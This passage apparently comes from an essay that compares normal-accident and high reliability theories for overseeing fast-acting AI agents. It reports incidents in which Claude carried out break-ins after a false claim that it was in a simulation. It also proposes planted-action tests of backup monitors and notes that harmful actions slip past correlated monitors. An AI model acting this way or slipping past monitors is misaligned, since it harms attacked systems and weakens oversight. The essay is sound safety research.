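| Should the company add a second monitor? | Only if it is simple and fails for different reasons | Yes, if staff keep testing both |
| How should people stop a failure? | Slow the agent down so that stopping it is less urgent | Let anyone on duty stop it without fear of blame |
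| What if the risk is still too high? | Do not deploy the agent | Improve the organisation, then try again |

The recent incidents fit either theory. The Claude break-ins fit Perrow's because they took both a false statement about a simulation and a faulty network setting, and neither would have caused the attacks alone. They also fit the organisational explanation, because asking Haddon-Cave's question, "Can you show me?", about the supposedly missing internet connection would have prevented them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, leans towards the organisational explanation. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his view that people should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

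But high reliability theory comes from studies of organisations that had stable equipment and years to train people on it. Sailors on an aircraft carrier could also see when a plane was coming in badly. An AI company may replace its model before its staff have learned how the old one fails, and an agent can finish a harmful task before anyone reads the log. These differences favour Perrow's advice for agents that act quickly, at least until companies have better evidence.

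A company can inexpensively test how much a backup monitor helps by planting harmful actions and counting how many get past both monitors. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of an agent's harmful actions. If they fail independently, only 1 per cent will get past both. If the second misses half of whatever the first misses, perhaps because the same language model runs both, 5 per cent will. A result near 1 per cent would support the Berkeley group's confidence in backups, and one near 10 per cent would support Perrow's doubts.

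A larger experiment would vary the organisation and the system separately. Researchers could simulate failures with agents that act at once and agents that wait ten minutes before any irreversible step, and test each kind with both trained and untrained response teams. If training prevents most of the damage even with the fast agents, the result would support high reliability theory. If only the delay helps, a company should slow its agents down before it spends more on drills.
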